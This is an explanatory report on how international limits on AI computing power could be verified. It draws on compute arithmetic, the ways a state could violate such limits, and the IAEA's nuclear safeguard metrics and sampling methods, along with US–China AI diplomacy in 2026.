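# Verification and Effectiveness Metrics for Rules on AI Computing Power

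## What a compute rule asks inspectors to check

A compute rule limits the computing power that a state or company may use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or requires it to declare such use above a certain threshold. Verification checks whether the parties comply, by inspecting sites, counting equipment, reading records and monitoring remotely. As of late November 2026, no published agreement between states combines a limit on compute with a way of verifying it. Figures on how well such checks would work therefore come from proposals, technical studies and the enforcement of export controls on chips. Older inspection regimes provide firmer evidence, especially nuclear safeguards, where inspectors set numerical targets for what a check should detect and how soon. A regime for chips would have four competing aims: detecting violations, letting others see enough to be convinced,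 keeping costs down, and treating parties with the same obligations alike.

### Why the rules would attach to chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Analysts measure the size of a computing job in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the individual additions and multiplications it involves. They measure the speed of hardware in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Most proposals would limit training runs, the weeks or months in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. A large run takes place in a data centre, a site that houses thousands of chips with their power supply, cooling and network. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. A compute threshold is the amount above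 which a rule applies, measured in FLOP for a training run or in H100-equivalents for a cluster of chips.

Simple arithmetic connects the two kinds of threshold. The compute of a training run is

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, $u$ the fraction of that speed which the run achieves, and $t$ its length in seconds. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at about $10^{25}$ FLOP. An H100 peaks at roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in the number format usual for training. If a run achieves 40% of that, a single chip would need about 800 years for the job, 10,000 chips about 29 days, and 1,000 chips a little under ten months. Nobody trains such a model on a few machines in an office. But a ban on clusters of 10,000 chips would not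 stop a patient developer who has 1,000, so a limit on clusters and a limit on runs are different rules, and inspectors would need different evidence for each.

The case for regulating AI through hardware rests on the need for thousands of chips, which are difficult to make and, in bulk, difficult to hide. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest features. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, uses nuclear controls as a model, arguing that international institutions let peaceful nuclear energy spread while slowing the spread of weapons by controlling access to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, treats monitoring training compute as the most straightforward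 kind of verifiable AI limit, because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require their operators to hand over usage logs.

Chip supply may not stay concentrated in a few firms. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy while China tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought China was many years behind. If China succeeded, a regime based on the sales records of a few Western and Taiwanese firms would cover a shrinking share of chips.

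### The rule, the checks and the response

A regime of this kind has three parts that discussions often conflate: the rule, the checks and the response. The rule sets out what the parties may not do or must report. The checks are anything that could reveal a breach. Wasil and colleagues write that checks should ideally be very likely to detect a breach, and to do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The response is what the other parties do once they know of a breach, from a diplomatic protest to sanctions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed a regime in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the FLOP used in training runs, track chips and check what the chips were doing.

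Inspection bodies can usually check compliance but not enforce it. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, collects and evaluates evidence but cannot punish anyone. After whistleblowers exposed a secret Iranian nuclear programme, the agency inspected, found a violation and reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, then a deal with extensive inspections that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from it in 2018. Enforcement was weaker against Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IAEA's counterpart for chemical arms, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia backed Syria and the Security Council took no stricter measures.

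So a regime can fail even if its checks worked. The effectiveness of verification therefore has to mean how well the checks detect violations, rather than whether everyone obeys. Detection and compliance do affect each other, but even a 90% chance of detection deters little if the violator expects an ally to veto any penalty.

The checks available to inspectors also affect what a rule covers. War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban and settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection. Negotiators on AI could likewise limit only what satellites can see.

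### Three ways to break a rule

Suppose a state has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents and promised not to carry out training runs above some threshold. It could remove 2,000 of the chips and leave older cards in the racks. This is diversion, the removal of declared items from their permitted place or use. It could also train a forbidden model on the declared chips while telling inspectors that they are being used to answer users' questions, which is misuse. Or it could train the model at a site unknown to inspectors, which is undeclared capacity.

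Wasil and colleagues use only two categories, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, and describe ten methods for detecting them. Diversion is a separate category here because inspectors can check it against a declared number. If a declaration lists 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 8,000, the inspector knows that 2,000 are unaccounted for. An undeclared site has no declared count to compare against, and a chip count does not reveal misuse because the chips are all there. The table regroups the ten methods accordingly, and several serve more than one purpose.

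| Violation | What inspectors need to establish | Methods that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Whether the declared chips are still there | Data centre inspections, chip location tracking |
| Misuse | What the declared chips have been computing | Inspections of AI developers, data centre inspections with activity logs, automatic reporting by the chips |
| Undeclared capacity | Whether other chips or sites exist | Satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections of chip factories |

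The three overlap in practice. Diverted chips are of little use until they are installed, so they normally become undeclared capacity somewhere else. But undeclared capacity can also come from chips that were never recorded, because a state made them domestically or bought them before the agreement began. Inspectors can therefore count the chips at every declared site correctly and still miss a large violation elsewhere.

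The methods also differ in what they require of the inspected state. Wasil and colleagues distinguish national means, such as satellites, which need no permission, from methods that require access to a site and methods that require special features in the chips. Most checks on undeclared capacity need no permission. For misuse, however, they think it likely that even an inspector inside the data centre could not detect an unauthorised training run unless the chips logged their activity. They also note that the real-world effectiveness of some hardware-based methods is still unknown.

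AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident. It describes inspectors working alongside laboratory and data centre staff, questioning them and examining the hardware by hand, and argues that these simple techniques would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. That may be right for a run that occupies most of a site for weeks, but the article does not estimate how often inspectors would miss one, and it covers only sites where inspectors are already present.

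### The IAEA as a model

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards, which are the inspections, records and analysis it uses for these checks. Writers on AI use the agency as a model partly because few international bodies do anything similar. Wasil observes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN, which also serve as models in this debate, mainly do research. For anyone interested in measurement, a better reason to study the IAEA is that it has a stated target, the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and has put numbers on both "timely" and "significant".

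Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary widely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has pointed to the IAEA as a possible model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested an International AI Agency above domestic regulators that would harmonise and monitor national rules tied to compute.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is weak because chips are physically harder to monitor. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so an inspector with the right detector can identify them and estimate how much is there. Chips give off no radiation, and although they draw power and produce heat while they run, so does every other chip in the building. A forbidden computation also leaves no lasting mark in the silicon. Manufacturers make AI chips by the million, and most of what the chips do is lawful, whereas few civilian activities require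 weapons-grade material. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn focus on this last difference in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that a policy modelled on nuclear control inflates expectations of what the international community can restrict. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* makes a similar objection and prefers civil aviation as the model, because states tightly restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

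*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that there may be no technical solution to the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Its alternative is an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty.

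People from the nuclear field tend to see the main difficulty as political. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda with James McKeon, argues that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification were political even when the technology was also lacking. The essay also distinguishes two kinds of verification that are often confused. IAEA safeguards check whether a state's civilian nuclear programme is civilian. Arms control verification is a bargain between rivals who each want to know whether the other is keeping to agreed limits. Its form changes with every treaty, from the very intrusive inspections of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the remote sensors that detect nuclear tests. A US–Chinese cap on training runs would be a bargain between rivals, yet most of the techniques its advocates borrow come from the IAEA.

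### Borrowing the tools without the institution

One reply to the sceptics is that parts of the IAEA could be useful for AI even if the whole institution does not transfer. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the agency's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate a state, and looks for an equivalent of each in model development and compute. She takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI. The tools belong to three streams of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects in its own inspections, and everything else, such as open sources. Much of the agency's confidence comes from comparing the streams, which can expose a false declaration that looks fine by itself. Krawec then judges each tool's feasibility by its technical complexity, whether it needs several states to cooperate, who would be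 willing to introduce it, and how soon they could.

She works through three of the tools in detail and gives each a different overall rating.

- **Open-source database: high.** The agency's system searches the web for keywords on the nuclear fuel cycle, takes in new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and an AI-generated score ranks their relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard entries, which takes each of them between five minutes and an hour a day. A public version for AI could gather model announcements, patents, company disclosures and shipping data on hardware. Independent researchers could build it without asking any government or developer.
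- **Voluntary reporting: medium.** States may send the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance extra trade data, and may send it monthly or quarterly where the formal duty is yearly. AI developers already publish system cards, documents on a model's capabilities and risks, and could add summaries of compute use. The scheme depends on their continued willingness.
- **Physical inventory listing: low.** A nuclear facility must itemise all its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares the list with what inspectors measure. The equivalent for a data centre would be a confidential inventory of chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound, but no body exists with the power to demand the list.

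Of the three tools, a compute rule most needs the inventory listing, because inspectors cannot check for diversion without it. Yet the listing scores lowest, because there is no institution to support it, not because counting servers is too difficult. The database scores highest but would mostly help with undeclared capacity, where Krawec expects its coverage to be incomplete. None of the three would let an outsider confirm what a declared chip is computing, and a developer's own summary of its compute use is the very claim that needs checking. The ratings are also one analyst's judgement of how feasible each tool is to introduce, and a tool that is easy to introduce may still detect very little. Krawec notes that verification only works against formal benchmarks, which AI development lacks.

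### Diplomacy in late 2026

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Their presidents made it a standing dialogue at a summit in Washington later that month. The two governments published nearly identical texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses AI. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and for a channel to communicate about incidents. Neither text, as quoted, sets a limit on compute or provides for any inspection. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what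 information each side would share.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September, which is domestic and voluntary. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's September report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The auditor would provide some check, but on a company rather than a country, and the reported terms include no compute limit to audit against.

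Further US-China meetings in November produced little that bears on verification. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the talks on 10 November as technical-level exchanges with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, by Bessent's account in The Straits Times, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This rule does not concern compute, and Bessent mentioned no way to check it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the White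 House had not released its own account by the day after the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Researchers from the US and China have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and group the ways of checking them into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others and that they need further research and testing.

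On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls again, partly to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. A rented chip stays in its rack and may be listed correctly in every inventory, so inspectors could not tell who is using it by counting chips.

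## How nuclear safeguards turn a promise into detection goals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but it does not specify how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, or how soon. The agency's model agreement with these states, INFCIRC/153 (1972), is more specific. It defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection.

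The words "purposes unknown" relieve the agency of having to prove that missing material went into a weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020). Inspectors look for anomalies, such as a container that holds less than the records show, and ask the state to explain them. If the state has no reasonable explanation and a weapons purpose is plausible, the agency should report the case to its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee its work. A similar clause in a compute agreement would let inspectors report missing chips without having to show what anyone had trained on them.

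### Four numbers from one sentence

The objective still does not specify how many containers an inspector should open or when to come back. The IAEA left those decisions to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes what the panel did, but mainly attacks the results. Thomas Cochran was then a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation.

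SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and concluded that the objective needed numbers for four terms. "Significant quantities" became an amount in kilograms, and "timely" became a detection time. The "risk" of detection became a detection probability, which is the chance that safeguards reveal a diversion of a given size if one has happened. The fourth term was the false alarm probability, the chance that the statistics show material missing when none is. The objective does not mention false alarms, but without a limit on them, inspectors could detect every diversion by always raising an alarm. In 1977 the panel sent its estimates for all four to the agency's director of safeguards.

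At least some early proposals of this kind had thin support. Two days before talks in Europe, the US State Department sent a cable suggesting quantities, detection probabilities and false alarm rates for IAEA safeguards. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the figures came mainly from the government's arms control agency. Nobody had derived them from a formal study or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another, and the executive branch regarded them only as desirable goals. These were American suggestions, and SAGSI may have had better grounds for its own figures, but the episode is a reason not to assume that every number in the system comes from physics.

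### Enough material for one bomb

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the current values as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. Because the 25 kg refers to the isotope alone, it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%.

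These figures are larger than the amount in a finished weapon because they allow for material lost in chemical conversion and machining. The IAEA also warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, depends on a judgement about who might divert the material and how good they are at building weapons, as well as on the properties of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore also says it is a mistake to describe the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. The uranium values have been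 stable since at least the IAEA's first glossary in 1980, according to an article that Moore quotes.

### A month, three months or a year

The time goals are based on how long a state would need to turn the material it has removed into the metal parts of a bomb, which the IAEA calls the conversion time. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state already has secret workshops, that its technicians have practised on substitute materials, and that the non-nuclear parts are built and tested. They exclude the time needed to transport the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

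In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and wrote that it should roughly equal the conversion time. The agency then set target detection times, called timeliness goals, for broad categories of material. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. The table lists them with the quantities and conversion times, which are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

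| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235, or 10 tonnes natural or 20 tonnes depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

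Inspectors have more time with irradiated fuel, which has been inside a reactor, because a state must first separate out the plutonium, and the fuel is so radioactive that this requires a shielded chemical plant. They also have more time with low-enriched uranium, because the state must enrich it further. The goals could also be longer in a state where the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity, since the short times are based on a state having secret workshops, which such a state would lack.

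The inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component covers slow diversion, such as a state removing 160 grams of plutonium a week until it has a significant quantity, 8 kg, after 50 weeks. Inspectors check for this by comparing the facility's records with the material present, usually once a year. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion, in which a state removes all 8 kg at once, and requires visits between these checks. The IAEA has given the quantity component more weight in its overall evaluations, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017).

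### How many containers to open

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. They first choose a detection probability, then work out how large a random sample they need to reach it. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists 90% as the "high" level and 20% as the "low" one, and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. Planners choose among these levels based on how thorough they want the inspection to be, whereas the other two goals follow from facts about bombs.

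Suppose a store holds $N$ containers, of which a state has falsified $d$, and inspectors measure $n$ chosen at random. Any one falsified container escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/N$. The chance that all $d$ of them escape is then roughly $(1 - n/N)^d$. If inspectors want a detection probability $p$, they set this expression equal to $1 - p$ and solve for the sample size:

$$n \approx N\left(1 - (1-p)^{1/d}\right)$$

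The significant quantity determines $d$. If a store holds 500 cans with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each, a state that wants 8 kg must empty at least five, so $N = 500$ and $d = 5$. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors have to measure 185. For 50% they need 65, and for 20% they need 22. The formula is approximate because each can drawn slightly changes the odds for the next, but the error is small. An exact calculation for 185 cans gives 90.2%. A 99% chance would take 301 cans, and certainty would take 496.

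Instead of emptying five cans, a clever diverter could take 160 grams from each of 50 and still get 8 kg. With 50 falsified cans, a sample of 23 has a 90% chance of including at least one, but the inspector has to notice that a can is a tenth short. The IAEA distinguishes between gross defects (all or most of the material is missing), partial defects, and bias defects (only a small fraction is missing). Inspectors can therefore divide a sample among several methods and keep the most precise measurements to a minimum.

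The formula gives only the chance of selecting a falsified item. The instrument may then fail to detect the falsification, so the actual detection probability can be lower than the level inspectors chose. If a detector identifies an emptied can 80% of the time, the 185 measurements in the example give a detection probability of about 83%.

The chance of detection also depends on how long inspections continue. If inspectors draw a fresh sample every month, and each sample has a 20% chance of including an emptied can, they have a 93% chance of picking one at some point during the year, provided the state leaves the cans as they are. Their chance of picking one in the first month is still 20%. A detection probability without a stated period is therefore a poor measure of timely detection. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives, as an example of a performance target, the required probability of detecting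 the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time.

The fourth number is the false alarm probability. Because every measurement has some error, a strict test will sometimes show a loss where there is none. The agency's 2001 glossary put this probability at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. It is kept low because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy.

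The sampling formula doesn't depend on radioactivity, so it would also work for server racks if inspectors could tell a genuine rack from a dummy and someone had decided how many missing chips would be significant.

### Cochran's objections

Cochran thought the IAEA had set its quantities too high. In an earlier NRDC report, he had proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kg. That figure matches NRDC's estimate that a state with high technical capability would need about 1 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton explosion. A state with low capability would need 6 kg for a 20-kiloton explosion, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. With an allowance for manufacturing losses, the IAEA's 8 kg is a fair figure for the low-capability state but far too high for the high-capability one. Whether the IAEA's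 figure is wrong therefore depends on which kind of state it should be concerned about. Cochran's case is strongest for a regime that applies to every state, because several states without nuclear weapons have first-rate physicists and engineers.

Cochran also found that the values for different materials were inconsistent. One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 20% is 375 kg, which would yield nearly 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium after further enrichment, or about three significant quantities of that material. The 10-tonne value for natural uranium is more consistent. He calculated that producing 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes between 5 and 11 tonnes of natural uranium, depending on how thoroughly the plant extracts the uranium-235.

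Lower thresholds would make verification more expensive. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium threshold to 4 kg would mean inspecting about twice as often, with a huge effect on the budget of an agency that is already short of money. The doubling is plausible where material accumulates steadily, as at a plant that separates plutonium. In a store, inspectors would need larger samples rather than more frequent visits, because the interval between visits depends on conversion time. In the 500-can example, a 4 kg threshold raises the sample needed for 90% detection from 185 cans to 268. With Cochran's 1 kg threshold, inspectors would have to be able to detect a single emptied can, which would require measuring 450.

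Cochran's second objection concerns time. He accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal and checks it against the Hiroshima bomb. From the dates when the uranium left the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and the finished parts left New Mexico, he infers that Los Alamos made the last components in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the timeliness goal for the same material is a month. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, explains that the goals are meant to detect a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb, but the goal for metal is longer than the IAEA's own conversion time. If inspectors come every 30 days on a known schedule, a state that removes the metal the day after a visit can have its components ready about three weeks before the next one. Cochran says actual visits were even less frequent because of limited resources and resistance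 from member states.

The IAEA bases its conversion times on the worst case, a state that has already made all the preparations. A state that still had to build its workshop would need longer, so the one-month goal has some slack in most countries, but not against a state that is fully prepared. Cochran recommended setting every goal at the lower end of the conversion time, which would mean inspectors had to check stocks of metal weekly.

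Yet he also thought even a week was far too short. Detection is supposed to let other states intervene, and in a week the agency's staff could not finish a report to the Board of Governors, let alone get the matter to the Security Council. A month would not be enough for diplomatic pressure either, even though the one-month goal is already too long to catch a bomb-maker in time.

No timeliness goal can solve this, because the material determines how much time there is. Even if an alarm went off the moment the metal left the building, the world would have 7 to 10 days plus the time needed for transport and assembly. Cochran therefore proposed that states without nuclear weapons should not possess a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or any plants to enrich uranium. He also proposed that they should not separate plutonium from used fuel on any scale, even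 for research, because the shielded laboratories for such work could also produce plutonium for a weapon. *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) in the United States, also argues that early detection is impracticable in a country with ready access to nuclear explosives.

The objection is weaker if we also count deterrence, the second half of the IAEA's objective. The prospect of detection may deter a government that fears sanctions, even if detection would come too late to prevent a bomb. The IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects more of it where its detection capabilities are greater.

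### Guidelines that became a yardstick

The obvious defence of the numbers is that they were never meant as guarantees. Cochran himself reports that SAGSI carefully described its values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The IAEA therefore does not break a rule when it misses a goal. A state also gains no right to divert the first 7 kg, because diverting any amount to a weapon violates its agreement.

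The defence answers only part of Cochran's complaint, though. Evaluation was one of the two purposes from the start, and by the early 1980s, according to NTI, the IAEA was grading the inspections at each facility by how far they met the goal of detecting at least one significant quantity in time. If that quantity is too large, inspectors can meet the goal in full at a plant that has lost enough plutonium for a bomb, even if the number is only a guideline. Likewise, the one-month goal for metal is looser than the agency's own reasoning about conversion times supports, whatever its legal status.

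The defence works better against the charge that the IAEA cannot reach its goals. According to NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the agency could not meet them at large plants that process plutonium in bulk. Small measurement errors on a very large flow can hide a significant quantity. If the goals had been binding, the IAEA would have had to declare such plants impossible to safeguard or raise the permitted loss until they passed. Because the goals were guidelines, it could leave them unchanged and openly miss them. Miller could show the shortfall because the agency had written its goals down.

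That kind of outside check has become harder. The 2022 glossary no longer has an entry for the one-month, three-month and one-year goals, although it still mentions timeliness goals in passing. In it, detection time is an estimate of how long inspectors have to notice a particular step on a state's possible route to a bomb. The agency now sets performance targets in internal plans for each state as a whole.

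## How the IAEA judges its work in a whole state

The IAEA's goals for quantity, time and probability apply to material that a state has declared. Inspectors could reach a 90% detection probability at every declared store and still have no chance of finding a weapons programme that uses only undeclared material. Iraq ran a large secret programme while it was under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors uncovered it only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

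The problem extended beyond Iraq. Roberts examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals while the activity continued. It detected violations in only one case. The *NGSI Report*, from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, concludes from the cases of Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya that effective safeguards must also uncover undeclared activities, including illicit purchasing and some work on the weapons themselves.

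### The response to Iraq

In 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that all nuclear material was under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements, the type the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. In 1995 the Board said that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of a state's declarations. A declaration is correct if the listed material is present as described, and complete if the list leaves nothing out. Counting and measuring can establish that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

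Meanwhile the agency had begun Programme 93+2, which the IAEA (2013) describes as an effort to better consider a state as a whole. Some of its measures, such as closer cooperation with the national and regional authorities that account for nuclear material, needed no new legal authority. For those that did, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States may add such a protocol to their safeguards agreements, and those that do must tell the agency about more of their nuclear-related activities and let inspectors into more places, in visits called complementary access. In a state without the protocol, the agency can still compare all the information it has, ask the state to explain discrepancies and, if the answers are inadequate, make a special inspection.

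### From a list of tasks to a list of objectives

Even after gaining new powers, the IAEA kept planning its routine work around the Safeguards Criteria, which inspectors had followed since the 1980s. The criteria set out the checks to make at each type of facility and how often. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), they listed activities without the objectives behind them, so inspectors concentrated on completing the activities. A state-level approach starts from the objectives. By August 2014 the agency was using such approaches in 53 states and planned to write one for every state with a safeguards agreement.

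A group of staff assigned to the state writes the approach. The group begins with generic objectives, which are the same for all states with the same type of agreement. For a comprehensive agreement there are three:

- to detect any diversion of declared material from declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of material at declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole.

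For a compute rule, the equivalent objectives would be to detect diversion, misuse and undeclared capacity. But the IAEA does not pursue its full list of objectives in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to matter for such a rule. Both are among five nuclear powers with voluntary offer agreements, under which the only generic objective is to detect the withdrawal of material from facilities selected for inspection. The IAEA therefore reaches no conclusion about either country as a whole.

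For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the next step is acquisition path analysis. Staff work out every technically plausible way the state could get material suitable for a bomb, and break each path into steps. They do not analyse how the state would build the weapon or judge whether it intends to follow any of the paths.

In one of the IAEA's examples, a state has declared reactors, including a research reactor with a hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material). The state could remove spent fuel from a reactor, separate the plutonium in the hot cell (reprocessing) and turn it into metal at a secret site (conversion). IAEA staff write a technical objective for each step and choose measures that could meet it.

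| Step | Generic objective | Technical objective | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing spent fuel | Detect diversion of declared material | Detect diversion of spent fuel assemblies from declared reactors | Nuclear material accountancy, inspections |
| Reprocessing | Detect undeclared processing at a declared site | Detect undeclared reprocessing in the research reactor's hot cell | Checks of the building against its declared design, inspections |
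| Conversion to metal | Detect undeclared activities in the state | Detect undeclared conversion to plutonium metal anywhere in the state | Evaluation of open sources, complementary access where the state has accepted it |

Staff prioritize the objectives before deciding how much work each one needs. They consider how capable the state is of completing the path, how close the material is to weapons use, how many paths the objective covers, and whether the agency can address it effectively. These factors can conflict. For example, every plutonium path in the state may end with conversion to metal, so detecting that step would cover them all, but the conversion could take place in a small secret workshop, which is much harder to find than a missing fuel assembly.

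In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Cooley and Moran explain how the priorities become performance targets. For example, if the IAEA has already concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it might accept a lower detection probability or a longer detection time for the diversion of spent fuel, which is of little use for making a bomb without a reprocessing plant. They do not think the agency could sensibly score a state's general characteristics, although it could develop indicators for some elements. A state's poor cooperation does not change the objectives or priorities, because the technical paths are still the same, but inspectors may need more visits to meet the objectives.

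Where possible, the approach lists several measures for each objective so that staff can compare their costs. An annual implementation plan then lists the activities planned for that year.

Breaking a path into steps helps inspectors because the state has to complete every step unnoticed. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting the removal of spent fuel, a 50% chance of detecting reprocessing in the hot cell, and no chance of finding the metal workshop. If the first two chances are independent, the state has a 5% chance of completing both steps unnoticed (0.1 × 0.5), so the detection probability for the path is 95%. If the IAEA lowers its target for spent fuel to 50%, the path's detection probability falls to 75%. But a state that builds a secret reactor and a secret reprocessing plant avoids both checks, so the chance of detecting that path depends entirely on how well the IAEA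 searches for undeclared sites.

### Three questions about the year's work

At the end of the cycle, the IAEA evaluates its own effectiveness by checking whether the activities in the annual plan meet the objectives of the state-level approach, whether inspectors carried out all of those activities, and whether their work attained the technical objectives to the planned level.

In the spent fuel example, suppose the annual plan is four visits to the reactor and a camera over the fuel pond. If the state also keeps fuel in a separate store that nobody visits, the plan does not meet the objective. If inspectors make only three of the four visits, they have not carried out the plan. If they make all four but the camera is broken for two months, they have done everything they planned and still cannot tell whether fuel left the pond. If the agency counted only completed inspections, this last case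 would look like a success. When the agency falls short on an objective, it may plan more activities.

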